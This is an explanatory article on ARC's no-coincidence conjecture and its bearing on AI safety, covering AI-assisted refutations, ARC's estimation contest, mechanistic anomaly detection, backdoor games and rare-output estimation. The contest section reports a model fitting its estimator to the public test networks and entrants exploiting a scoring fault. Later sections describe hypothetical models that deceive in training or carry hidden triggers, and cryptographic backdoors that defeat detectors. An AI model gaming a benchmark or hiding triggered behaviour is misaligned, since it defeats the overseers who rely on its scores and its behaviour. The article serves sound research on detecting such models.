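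## What automated provers and computer search can do

In 2026, AI systems helped refute several conjectures that mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists had taken seriously. Whether they can help with the no-coincidence conjecture depends largely on how well a computer can check their answers. When there is a clear test of success, a program can try thousands of ideas, and nobody has to trust the program. Answers are much easier to check for some tasks related to the conjecture than for others.

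| Task | A successful answer | What a computer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the whole conjecture | A proof or refutation that covers every possible verifier | A complete formal proof, but no partial progress |
| Refute one particular verifier | A circuit that has P but that the verifier rejects | The circuit, if it is small |
| Refute the conjecture under a hardness assumption | An ordinary proof | The proof, once someone has formalised it |
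| Estimate a network's average output | A program | Its error on new random networks |

### Stating the conjecture in Lean

The UK government's AI Security Institute includes the conjecture in its research agenda, where *Computational Complexity Theory* lists proving it as the first example problem under heuristic arguments. A search program would get no feedback on this task, because no single circuit or family of circuits can refute the conjecture and no amount of testing can confirm it. An automated prover could still look for a complete proof.

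Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. Before a prover can work on the conjecture in Lean, someone has to state it there, which requires several definitions:

- **Circuits.** A circuit is a list of gates, each with three different wires and a permutation of the eight patterns of three bits. Given this, property P takes only a few lines.
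- **Random circuits.** For each n, ARC's distribution contains finitely many circuits, all equally likely. "99% of random circuits" can therefore be a count, with no need for probability theory.
- **The verifier.** This is the hardest part. It needs a model of computation, a way to write circuits as strings, and polynomial limits on V's running time and on the length of the advice.
- **The order of the choices.** V and its polynomial limits must come before n. If the limit on running time could depend on n, V could try every input, and the conjecture would be true for an uninteresting reason.
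- **The smallest sizes.** The statement should apply only when n is large enough.

Leaving out the last item would make the formal statement false, because more than 1% of random circuits have P at n = 1. A prover could quickly find this and return a correct, machine-checked refutation that does not apply to larger circuits. A formal version of Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture would probably have a similar fault at every size, because the property it uses is too common.

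A prover could also find a formal proof that is valid but unhelpful because it relies on an uninteresting reason. If the conjecture is true for the reasons ARC hopes, there is probably no proof to find, and it would be more useful to ask an AI system for a specific V that survives serious attempts to break it.

### Searching for a circuit that a verifier misses

A single circuit can refute a particular V. For example, suppose V accepts a circuit only if the advice names a surviving bit that gives the circuit P, meaning one that starts and ends among the last n wires, never combines with other bits and comes out flipped. This V almost never accepts a random circuit, but it misses a circuit with only two gates:

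1. The first gate flips the last wire if wire 1 carries a 1.
2. The second gate flips the last wire if wire 1 carries a 0.

On each input, exactly one of the gates flips the last wire. An input that ends in 0 therefore always gives an output that ends in 1, so the circuit has P. V rejects the circuit regardless of the advice, because both gates combine the last bit with the bit on wire 1 and every other wire is idle. For n = 1, only four inputs end in 0, so anyone can check the circuit by hand.

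A slightly better V would merge neighbouring gates before following the bits. It would accept this circuit, and someone would need a cleverer one to refute it. A computer could look for that circuit with the help of a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies a logical formula:

1. Choose a few inputs that end in n zeros, and find a circuit for which none of them is an exception to P.
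2. Ask the solver for an exception among all the inputs. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1.
3. If there is none, the circuit has P. Ask the solver for an advice string that makes V accept it.
4. If there is no such string either, V fails on this circuit. Otherwise, look for another one.

The solver can also print a proof that the circuit has no exceptions, which weakens the method because V could have received the proof as advice if it is short. Any V can be modified to accept such proofs without making new mistakes, since a circuit with a valid proof has P. Only circuits for which the solver's proof is extremely long could then refute V, and the solver's running time is at least the length of the proof.

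A computer search could also find circuits that have P by chance, which should exist up to n = 15 with ARC's n³ gates. If a search at n = 10 returned a circuit that has P and no visible structure, nobody could tell whether it had P by chance or for a reason that V should be able to check. Either way, the circuit would not count against V, because V can use brute force at that size.

For n of 16 or more, circuits of ARC's size should not have P by luck, but checking them soon becomes too slow. For n = 16, trying every input takes about 1.8 × 10^13 gate operations, or about five hours at a billion operations per second. The same check takes more than three months for n = 20 and more than 500 years for n = 25. More computers would extend this range by only a few values of n, because each increase of n by one multiplies the work by more than four.

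Smaller circuits are a better choice for such tests. For n = 12, with gates placed anywhere on the 36 wires, we should expect a circuit to have P by luck only at about 210 gates. A circuit with 150 gates that has P should therefore have some structure. A computer can check whether it has P by trying all 16.8 million inputs in a few seconds. But very little structure may be enough. One idle wire halves the number of different cases, and there are enough circuits with 150 gates and one idle wire that some should have P.

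The main difficulty is finding a circuit worth testing, because a random circuit with P almost always has it for the simplest reasons, which V will already handle. The counterexample to the bunkbed conjecture came from a construction that random searches had missed, and finding a circuit on which a good V fails would probably also take a new idea.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, an AI system supplied a counterexample of this kind to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens space, and the conjecture said that another polynomial map must then reverse it. Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the conjecture in this form in 1939.

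Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, announced a counterexample on X on 20 July, in a post that Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces. He had used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
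- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm immediately. But the map sends the points (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can therefore check that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions without trusting Claude, Alpöge or a long argument.

The result was surprising partly because so much earlier evidence had suggested that the Jacobian conjecture was true. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, computations had confirmed the two-dimensional case for polynomials up to degree 100, and several mathematicians had published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. The two-dimensional case is still open. When the article appeared, Alpöge had not explained how he prompted the model.

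The counterexample is also a good test for the no-coincidence principle. Multiplying out the determinant produces many terms that contain x, y or z, and all of them cancel. This looks like a coincidence that needs a reason, and none is apparent from the formulas. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one can check the counterexample but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

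A small circuit with property P that V rejects would be almost as easy to check as Alpöge's map. But it would rule out only that choice of V, whereas a single map refuted the Jacobian conjecture.

### A refuted hypothesis in theoretical computer science

The closest analogue to a theorem about all large sizes is Jin's *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (2026). The hypothesis, from a STOC 2026 paper by Devadas, Hopkins, Kalai and colleagues, concerns certificates that a polynomial equals zero whenever its variables satisfy certain constraints.

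For example, suppose that x is 0 or 1 and that w stands for "x AND y", so that x² − x = 0 and w − xy = 0. Then wx − w must also be 0, because w can be 1 only if x is. A Nullstellensatz decomposition proves this by writing the polynomial as a combination of the constraints:

wx − w = x·(w − xy) − 1·(w − xy) + y·(x² − x).

The sizes of this decomposition's coefficients add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the polynomial's own coefficients add up to 2. The hypothesis was that, for a system of constraints called the AND code, every polynomial that the constraints force to be 0 has a decomposition whose coefficient sizes add up to at most polynomially more than the sum of the polynomial's own coefficients.

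Jin proved that some of these polynomials need exponentially large coefficients. The proof uses duality, a standard way to show that a quantity cannot be small. Write f = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + …, where each g is a constraint multiplied by a product of variables. Let L be a linear function that turns polynomials into numbers and never gives any g a value above 1 or below −1. Then

|L(f)| ≤ |c₁| + |c₂| + …

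A single L for which L(f) is huge therefore rules out every small decomposition of f. Jin constructed such an L and credits the core idea of the proof to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model. Jin then verified the proof and reorganised it for clarity. The May 2026 preprint also extends the result to a related type of proof for which nobody had such a bound.

The hypothesis resembles the first condition of the no-coincidence conjecture, since both say that everything with a certain property has a manageable certificate. But the hypothesis fixed the form of the certificate, so Jin's theorem is comparable to a proof that one particular V fails at infinitely many sizes, such as a proof that some circuits with P do not compress. Even that would be harder than Jin's problem, where duality works because a decomposition is a weighted sum. V can process its advice in any way, and there is no general method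 for ruling out every advice string at once.

Refuting the whole conjecture under a hardness assumption would also take an ordinary proof, and Jin's paper suggests that an AI system could contribute to one. If the proof were long and nobody had formalised it, experts would have to check it by hand. In 2026, after an OpenAI model helped solve an 80-year-old Paul Erdős problem, sixteen mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration. According to Smithsonian magazine, it warns against announcing results before other mathematicians can evaluate them. The warning hardly mattered for Alpöge's map, which was easy to check, but it would matter for a long argument about obfuscation.

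### ARC's estimation contest

Estimation algorithms are much easier to test, because a computer can score them. In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge for algorithms that estimate the average output of random networks. ARC encourages contestants to use language models and cites their use as one reason for holding the contest, since some of its core problems now seem open to gradual improvement on a well-defined measure.

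Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average value of every neuron over normally distributed inputs. As AIcrowd describes the scoring, the organisers run each network on a very large number of inputs to get reference values, and only the final layer counts. The score for a network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, share of the computing budget used),

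and lower scores are better. A program that exceeds the budget gets the score for guessing 0 everywhere. The final ranking uses new networks that no contestant has seen.

After a warm-up round, Phase 1 used networks with 32 hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its compute budget was enough to run a network on about 65,000 inputs. The best methods were mostly variations on sampling. *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong* (amalgonim, 2026) describes one that scored 40 times better than covariance propagation, the mechanistic baseline that came with the contest software. Most of its advantage over plain sampling came from spreading the samples more evenly and storing the weights as 32-bit numbers. The 32-bit weights helped because the contest counts 64-bit arithmetic double against the budget.

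Wu and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks are the hardest case for ARC's approach. A participant, jamesrahenry (2026), later measured this more closely in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. On networks of the Phase 1 shape, a mechanistic baseline and plain sampling were about equally accurate with equal compute. The depth at which sampling overtook the baseline rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

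The organisers therefore changed the networks for Phase 2 to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives 17 October as the entry deadline. At the time of that announcement, the organisers were still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks. The scores here come from public leaderboards and participants' accounts, and the final rankings may differ.

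*Everything we tried*, by the participant 504aldo, gives the clearest evidence of AI involvement in Phase 2. Claude wrote every line of the estimator's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. On 10 September, the estimator ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard with a score of 5.4 × 10^−9. It beat ARC's covariance baseline, which scored 3.9 × 10^−7 (about 73 times worse), and the best sampling methods, which 504aldo puts at about 1.2 × 10^−6.

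It did so by building on ARC's own work. ARC's third-order cumulant algorithm would cost 3.7 times the budget on networks of this size. The new estimator gets most of the same information more cheaply:

- It keeps the third-order cumulants as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier layer, and needs four large matrix multiplications for each contribution at each layer instead of about seven.
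- It compresses the contributions from older layers into a smaller shared space, because they become simpler as they pass through the network.
- It approximates part of the fourth-order cumulants by multiplying the covariances by one number per layer. This halved the error at almost no cost.

Nobody knows why the last step works. The score showed that it reduced the error, but not what it was approximating. 504aldo labelled Claude's explanation as not validated. Another participant then tested the rule on a different set of fourth-order cumulants and found that it held almost exactly in the first layer but hardly at all in the last ones. The two had measured different quantities, and the exchange led 504aldo to correct an error in the description.

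ARC tries to reward understanding separately. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC prefers mechanistic ideas to heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody can decipher. Contestants must disclose how they used language models and mark any explanation they have not checked.

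Scores also depend on the reliability of the scoring system. ARC warned at the start that contestants could cheat its counter of arithmetic operations. jamesrahenry reports that one contestant in Phase 1 found and disclosed a fault that left some additions uncounted, which roughly doubled the computation budget. Another learned through a second language model that GPT-5.5 had fitted an estimator to the public test networks. Two leading entries, whose errors were too small for any published method to explain, disappeared from the leaderboard after a final rescore. Phase 2 forbids all significant computation outside the counter.

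Few contestants explained their methods, so it is hard to say how many of the strongest entries AI systems produced. The original version of the census, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites one contestant's scan of 1,405 graded submissions. Of these, 864 scored better than that contestant's own entry, and almost none of the 864 had a published explanation.

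## What a resolution would mean for detecting anomalous behaviour

The contest is about averages over random networks. For trained networks, ARC cares more about the rare inputs on which a model does something dangerous. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to decide whether a model's output on a particular input arises for the usual reasons, and low probability estimation aims to calculate how often a rare output would occur. ARC wants to use explanations for both, so resolving the conjecture would matter for both problems, though less directly than one might expect.

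### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the task with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If it predicts a picture of the diamond, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may have swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras. The proposed method has four steps:

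1. Collect trusted inputs on which the cameras show the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, of why the model predicts these pictures.
3. When the model predicts the same picture for a new input, check whether the explanation accounts for it.
4. If it does not, flag the input.

Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the detector has to find how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted inputs.

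For example, in a toy circuit, k is 1 if the lock holds, t₁ is 1 if someone tampers with the first camera, and t₂ is 1 if someone tampers with the second. The first camera's signal is A = k OR t₁ and the second's is B = k OR t₂, where 1 means the camera shows the diamond. The output f = A AND B is 1 when both cameras show it. On the trusted inputs, k is 1 nine times in ten and nobody tampers, so E[f] is 0.9 and all the variation in f comes from k. On an input with k = 0 and t₁ = t₂ = 1, the output is 1, as it would be for a safe diamond. But if we keep only the mechanism that explains the trusted inputs, and so leave t₁ and t₂ at 0, the output would be 0. The method flags the input because of this mismatch.

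Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. The method here flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. In the toy circuit, both methods would work, since t₁ is never 1 on trusted inputs. They could give different results in a large network, where the same parts may serve several purposes. ARC's example is a model that predicts videos accurately during training only because this helps it survive to pursue another goal, and that gives false answers once deployed. The model uses the same knowledge of the world in both cases, but ARC hopes that a detector could still tell them apart, because the model's answers vary with its beliefs in training and with its strategy once deployed.

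Nobody has built such a detector or, as Winer writes for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), even turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He cannot say how it would work and does not think his colleagues can either, although many of them remain optimistic. ARC has mostly put the task on hold while it works on explaining why models have low loss.

### The backdoor game

Backdoors are a special case with a precise definition. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when the input contains a secret trigger. ARC proposed testing anomaly detectors on backdoors because they are easy to create, even in tiny models, and it is easy to tell whether a detector has caught one.

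*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the test into a game about two functions that output 0 or 1. Both must come from the same class, such as decision trees of a given size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
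3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function and draw further examples of its behaviour.

The attacker must not see the trigger x* before choosing f. If each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input, an attacker who knew x* could choose the f that outputs 1 on x* and the f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on one input and be asked about a different input, so guessing would be the best strategy.

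The defender does not have to find the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who has only the model and no suspicious input cannot detect some backdoors in a feasible amount of time.

With unlimited computation, the best defender's probability of failing depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. This probability is within a constant factor of dε until it reaches 1/2, so the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

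The defender cannot succeed with a larger ε. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of labels is possible, and f labels them at random. The attacker flips the label of x*, which changes 1/d of the labels. The new labelling was just as likely as the original, so the defender can learn nothing from it.

The defender predicts the function's value at the given input from its values at other inputs, and raises the alarm if the prediction is wrong. Suppose d = 10 and ε is one in a million. A known method can learn from 100,000 random examples and predict a new value with an error rate of at most one in 10,000. There is at most a 10% chance that the examples include an input that the attacker changed. The defender can make this harmless by repeating the prediction many times with fresh examples and taking a majority vote. The chance of failure is then at most about one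 in 4,000.

The guarantee is weak for neural networks. The VC dimension of common types of network is at least about as large as the number of weights. With a billion weights, the theorem therefore helps only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

Limits on computation change the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a fast defender exists for it too, though the reverse can fail. For the class of all circuits of polynomial size, they show that no fast defender exists, under certain cryptographic assumptions. Their construction combines an obfuscator with a function F(k, x) that uses a secret key k to produce a random-looking bit for each input x. Roughly, it works as follows:

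1. The original f is an obfuscated program that computes F(k, x).
2. Once the trigger is known, the attacker makes a punctured key, which computes F everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the bit there.
3. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key and stores the wrong bit for x*.

A program with the full key behaves exactly like one with a punctured key and the correct bit stored, so a good obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. The punctured key reveals nothing about the stored bit, so a wrong bit looks the same as a correct one. A fast defender can therefore do little better than guess.

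However, f* has a short explanation. The punctured key, the stored bit and the obfuscator's random choices are enough to rebuild the program and reveal the trigger. The defender loses because it cannot find this information. ARC's plan to record structure during training would give a detector information that the defender in the game lacks, but the plan would not help someone who receives a finished network from a stranger.

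Some defences are much faster than learning. For decision trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing more than 20 yes-or-no questions to reach a leaf, so x* almost certainly reaches a leaf of f within 20 questions. If it also did so in f*, the two trees would disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those 40 or fewer questions, which is at least about one in a trillion inputs. If the backdoor is rarer than that, x* must therefore go deeper than 20 questions in f*, and the defender can flag any input that does.

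This defence is close to what ARC wants from anomaly detection, because it uses how the function processes the input and ignores the output. It relies on the special property that an input's path through a tree shows how rarely the function treats inputs that way. There is no known equivalent for neural networks.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Some dangerous behaviour may not show up on any input that testers try. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Low probability estimation is meant to reveal such behaviour in advance. The Alignment Research Center would use it in a form of adversarial training, in which one program searches for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while training changes the model to make them less likely. Sampling can't guide this training if catastrophes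 are so rare that no sample contains one.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) report experiments on how often a small transformer, choosing from 48,262 tokens, ranks an unlikely one first. They used eight kinds of input, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code, and drew each input token independently.

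For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true probabilities, then picked 256 rare tokens. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs. In that many runs, a token with a probability of one in a million has only about a 6% chance of appearing. The estimates of the true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

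They compared four methods:

- Two methods use importance sampling. One adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.
- Quadratic logit decomposition is the method that recombines two parts of the model's final values from different runs. It chooses the parts to be uncorrelated.
- A simple baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and reads off the chance that the gap closes.

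Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. This suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is the worse mistake. The loss is undefined for an estimate of 0, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve. The scores therefore depend more on how well the estimates track the true probabilities than on how accurate they were before the adjustment.

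The ranking was similar on the four kinds of input they had set aside until the methods were final, with importance sampling generally first and plain sampling last. They remained interested in the other approach because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the behaviour. If it finds none, its estimate is 0, and training against it is essentially ordinary adversarial training. The other approach works from the model's internal values, so it could in principle reduce the probability of a behaviour that nobody has triggered.

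*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns 0. The recombination method assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which can fail when internal values have extreme outliers. Suppose each part is very large and positive in one run in 2,000, and very large and negative equally often, but they are never both large in the same run. The parts are then uncorrelated. If the rare token needs both to be large and positive, its true probability is 0, but recombining the runs gives one in four million. The paper reports that the error in practice is mainly overestimation of rare events.

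The paper proposes a new family of scoring rules and a new estimator, which writes the probability as a product of probabilities that are easier to estimate. The estimator uses a series of rising score levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. With nine levels, each passed by one in ten of the inputs that reach it, 1,000 runs per level would estimate a probability of one in a billion to within about 30%, provided that one can draw independent inputs that have already passed the earlier levels. The score must also rise gradually. If a model misbehaves only when it reads one exact password, there may be no intermediate levels.

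### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* directs readers to three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a researcher who left ARC in January 2025 because he had become sceptical of its plans. He puts the chance that the full plan works at about zero. His colleagues usually put it at 10–20%, and in 2026 Christiano put it at about 10%.

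Matolcsi's main worry about finding explanations is that some facts about a model's behaviour can't be explained from inside the network. A model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation has to take this as given. But an explanation would be useless if it could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. He saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given. He also worried that a search that rewards deeper explanations might waste effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. The search might then spend its time deriving the theory of gravity and never get to the question of whether the model is deceptive.

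Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's view had changed. ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to predict from a chess network's weights how much losing its queen lowers its win rate against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing the games. The explanation would be about as long as the network and would grow during training, so nobody would have to choose which questions it should answer. The method would take only facts about the outside world as given, and would prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model.

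This deals with wasted effort by making a bolder claim, which experiments can test. It deals less well with facts about the world. Christiano acknowledges that separating those facts from facts about the model still takes substantial work, and ARC has not yet tried it on a trained network. Another ARC researcher had conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid the problem, because realistic models learn from real data.

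Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, argues that a detector would raise too many false alarms. Suppose that a thief attacks with tiny robots, and the AI guarding the diamond defeats them with robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data. In the toy circuit, the AI's robots would be a new bit r that keeps the diamond in place when the lock fails. The detector would flag this case just as it flags tampering. ARC agrees that very unusual events would cause false alarms, and Matolcsi suspects that a new type of drill would be enough to cause one.

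ARC's proposed solution is that tampering is fragile. If we remove half of the actions that tamper with the cameras, they will disagree. In the toy circuit, setting t₁ back to 0 makes one camera show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Setting r back to 0 makes both show an empty vault, which is bad but consistent. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several objections:

- Nobody knows how to remove part of a plan that exists only as a network's internal values. He also sees little connection between this test and ARC's explanations.
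- The number of possible subsets grows exponentially. He thinks that an efficient search could probably deal with this.
- An AI could hire people to tamper with all the cameras. Removing that single action leaves a consistent picture.
- If a thief tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI protects them all, removing half of the protection makes the cameras disagree, so the test flags an honest AI. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

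Betrayal may be even harder to detect. A model that always does whatever will gain it power behaves well in training and badly later for the same reason. ARC hopes that the two behaviours have different mechanisms. This may be correct, but it depends on what counts as a different mechanism, which no one has defined yet.

ARC often studies an easier version in which a slow, trusted model T defines the right answer. The task is to notice, without running T, when a fast, untrusted model U would disagree with it. In Matolcsi's chess counterexample, T could be an exhaustive search through all possible games, and U a strong neural network. They would often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

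Matolcsi counts the small-transformer experiments on low probability estimation as a negative result for ARC's method. He also doubts that multiplying probabilities works on real inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together about eight times in a trillion prompts. In real prompts they are probably correlated, and that correlation is a fact about people that the model's weights may not contain. ARC's answer is that the estimate only has to be as good as the information the model has, because a model cannot plan around a correlation it has no information about. This makes sense for a scheming model but not for accidental failures, which do not depend on a plan.

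Even a perfect estimate may be too small to use. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A distribution that people could construct today would produce the right factors with a probability below one in 10^300, so training would have almost no probability of bad behaviour to reduce. ARC accepts that this case needs a more sophisticated method, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

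### If the conjecture is true

Suppose someone finds a verifier V that appears to meet both conditions and whose advice describes why a circuit has property P. The Alignment Research Center says this would be a step toward formalising heuristic arguments. It could also help with the search for explanations. According to the Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, once there is a formal definition of an explanation and a verifier for it, finding an explanation becomes a search problem whose goal is easy to compute.

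Still, V would not be an anomaly detector, because it reads a circuit and an advice string but never a particular input. An attacker could take a circuit that has P for a clear reason and add a trigger, so that exactly one input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. V may still accept this circuit. To detect the trigger, we would need a second algorithm that compares the explanation with what happens on one input. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats how hard it is to tell mechanisms apart as a separate question.

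The advice might also be infeasible to find. Suppose a fast algorithm could find good advice for every circuit with P. Running it and then V would give a fast test that needs no outside advice, accepts every circuit with P, and rejects 99% of random ones. A good enough obfuscator rules out any such test. So if such obfuscators exist and the conjecture is true, every circuit with P has short advice, but no fast algorithm can find it for all of them from the circuit alone. To build a detector for trained networks, we would then need the training record, or some reason to think that training doesn't hide structure the way an obfuscator does.

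The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason, such as the compression test succeeding, and V would then not help with explanation. If NP = coNP, every true claim that a network never produces a certain output on inputs of a fixed size would have a short proof. If someone could find these proofs, they would be far better for safety than any heuristic argument.

A proof might also show that some verifier V works without identifying it. ARC would then have better grounds for believing that explanations exist, at least for reversible circuits, but would have no verifier to run. Putting the verifier in the advice would not solve this, because the advice could then contain a verifier that accepts everything.

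### If the conjecture is false

The conjecture might be false because of a mistake in its wording, as the literal version is at n = 1. The failure at n = 1 does not matter for detection, because those circuits have the property by chance. ARC allows for other mistakes it has not anticipated, and would presumably correct the statement and continue. A good test for such a failure is whether a small change to the statement, such as a different distribution of random circuits, removes it.

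The conjecture would fail more deeply if no reasonable repair could save it. For every fast V that rejects 99% of random circuits, there would then be circuits that have P but that V rejects whatever the advice. In the post announcing the conjecture, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that it would like to know if the conjecture is false, and that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and move to a new research direction.

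A refutation would show that some circuits resist explanation, but not that many do. For a given V, one missed circuit at each of infinitely many sizes would be enough. Dunbar and Aaronson read a refutation as showing that such circuits can be common, which is a stronger claim. At most about one random circuit in 2^n has P, and V might miss only a tiny share of those. To support their reading, a refutation would have to show how often missed circuits occur and in what distribution.

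We would learn even less about trained networks from a refutation. A refutation needs circuits that no fast algorithm can generate from short seeds, but training is a fast algorithm that does this for networks. Given the training data, a program and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network, and together they are much shorter than its weights. So the circuits in a refutation could not be the output of a fixed training procedure. This does little to help detection, however, because instructions for rerunning the training are not an explanation that would help anyone recognise a bad output.

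Some detection methods would also keep working if the conjecture were refuted. The majority vote in the backdoor game uses no explanation, and the defence for decision trees uses only the path of a single input. Importance sampling needs inputs that cause the behaviour, but no explanation of why they do. A refutation would mainly affect ARC's hope for a method that works on every network, including networks designed to defeat it.

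### If nobody settles it

A proof may be impossible, and a refutation would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, so the question may stay open for a very long time.

People could still use a V that has survived serious attacks, much as they use ciphers whose security nobody has proved. But V would deserve less trust than a cipher with the same record, because anyone can usually check that a cipher has been broken, while it can be infeasible to show that V has missed a circuit.

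Detectors can be tested before the conjecture is resolved. In the version of the backdoor test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers most demanding, the defender has to commit to an algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. ARC says that reliable success under these rules would be meaningful evidence that we can distinguish different mechanisms within a model. It also suggests tests closer to the real problem. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character answers a question wrongly. The model may do this because it lacks the correct answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant or lying. A detector given only cases of the first kind should flag the second.
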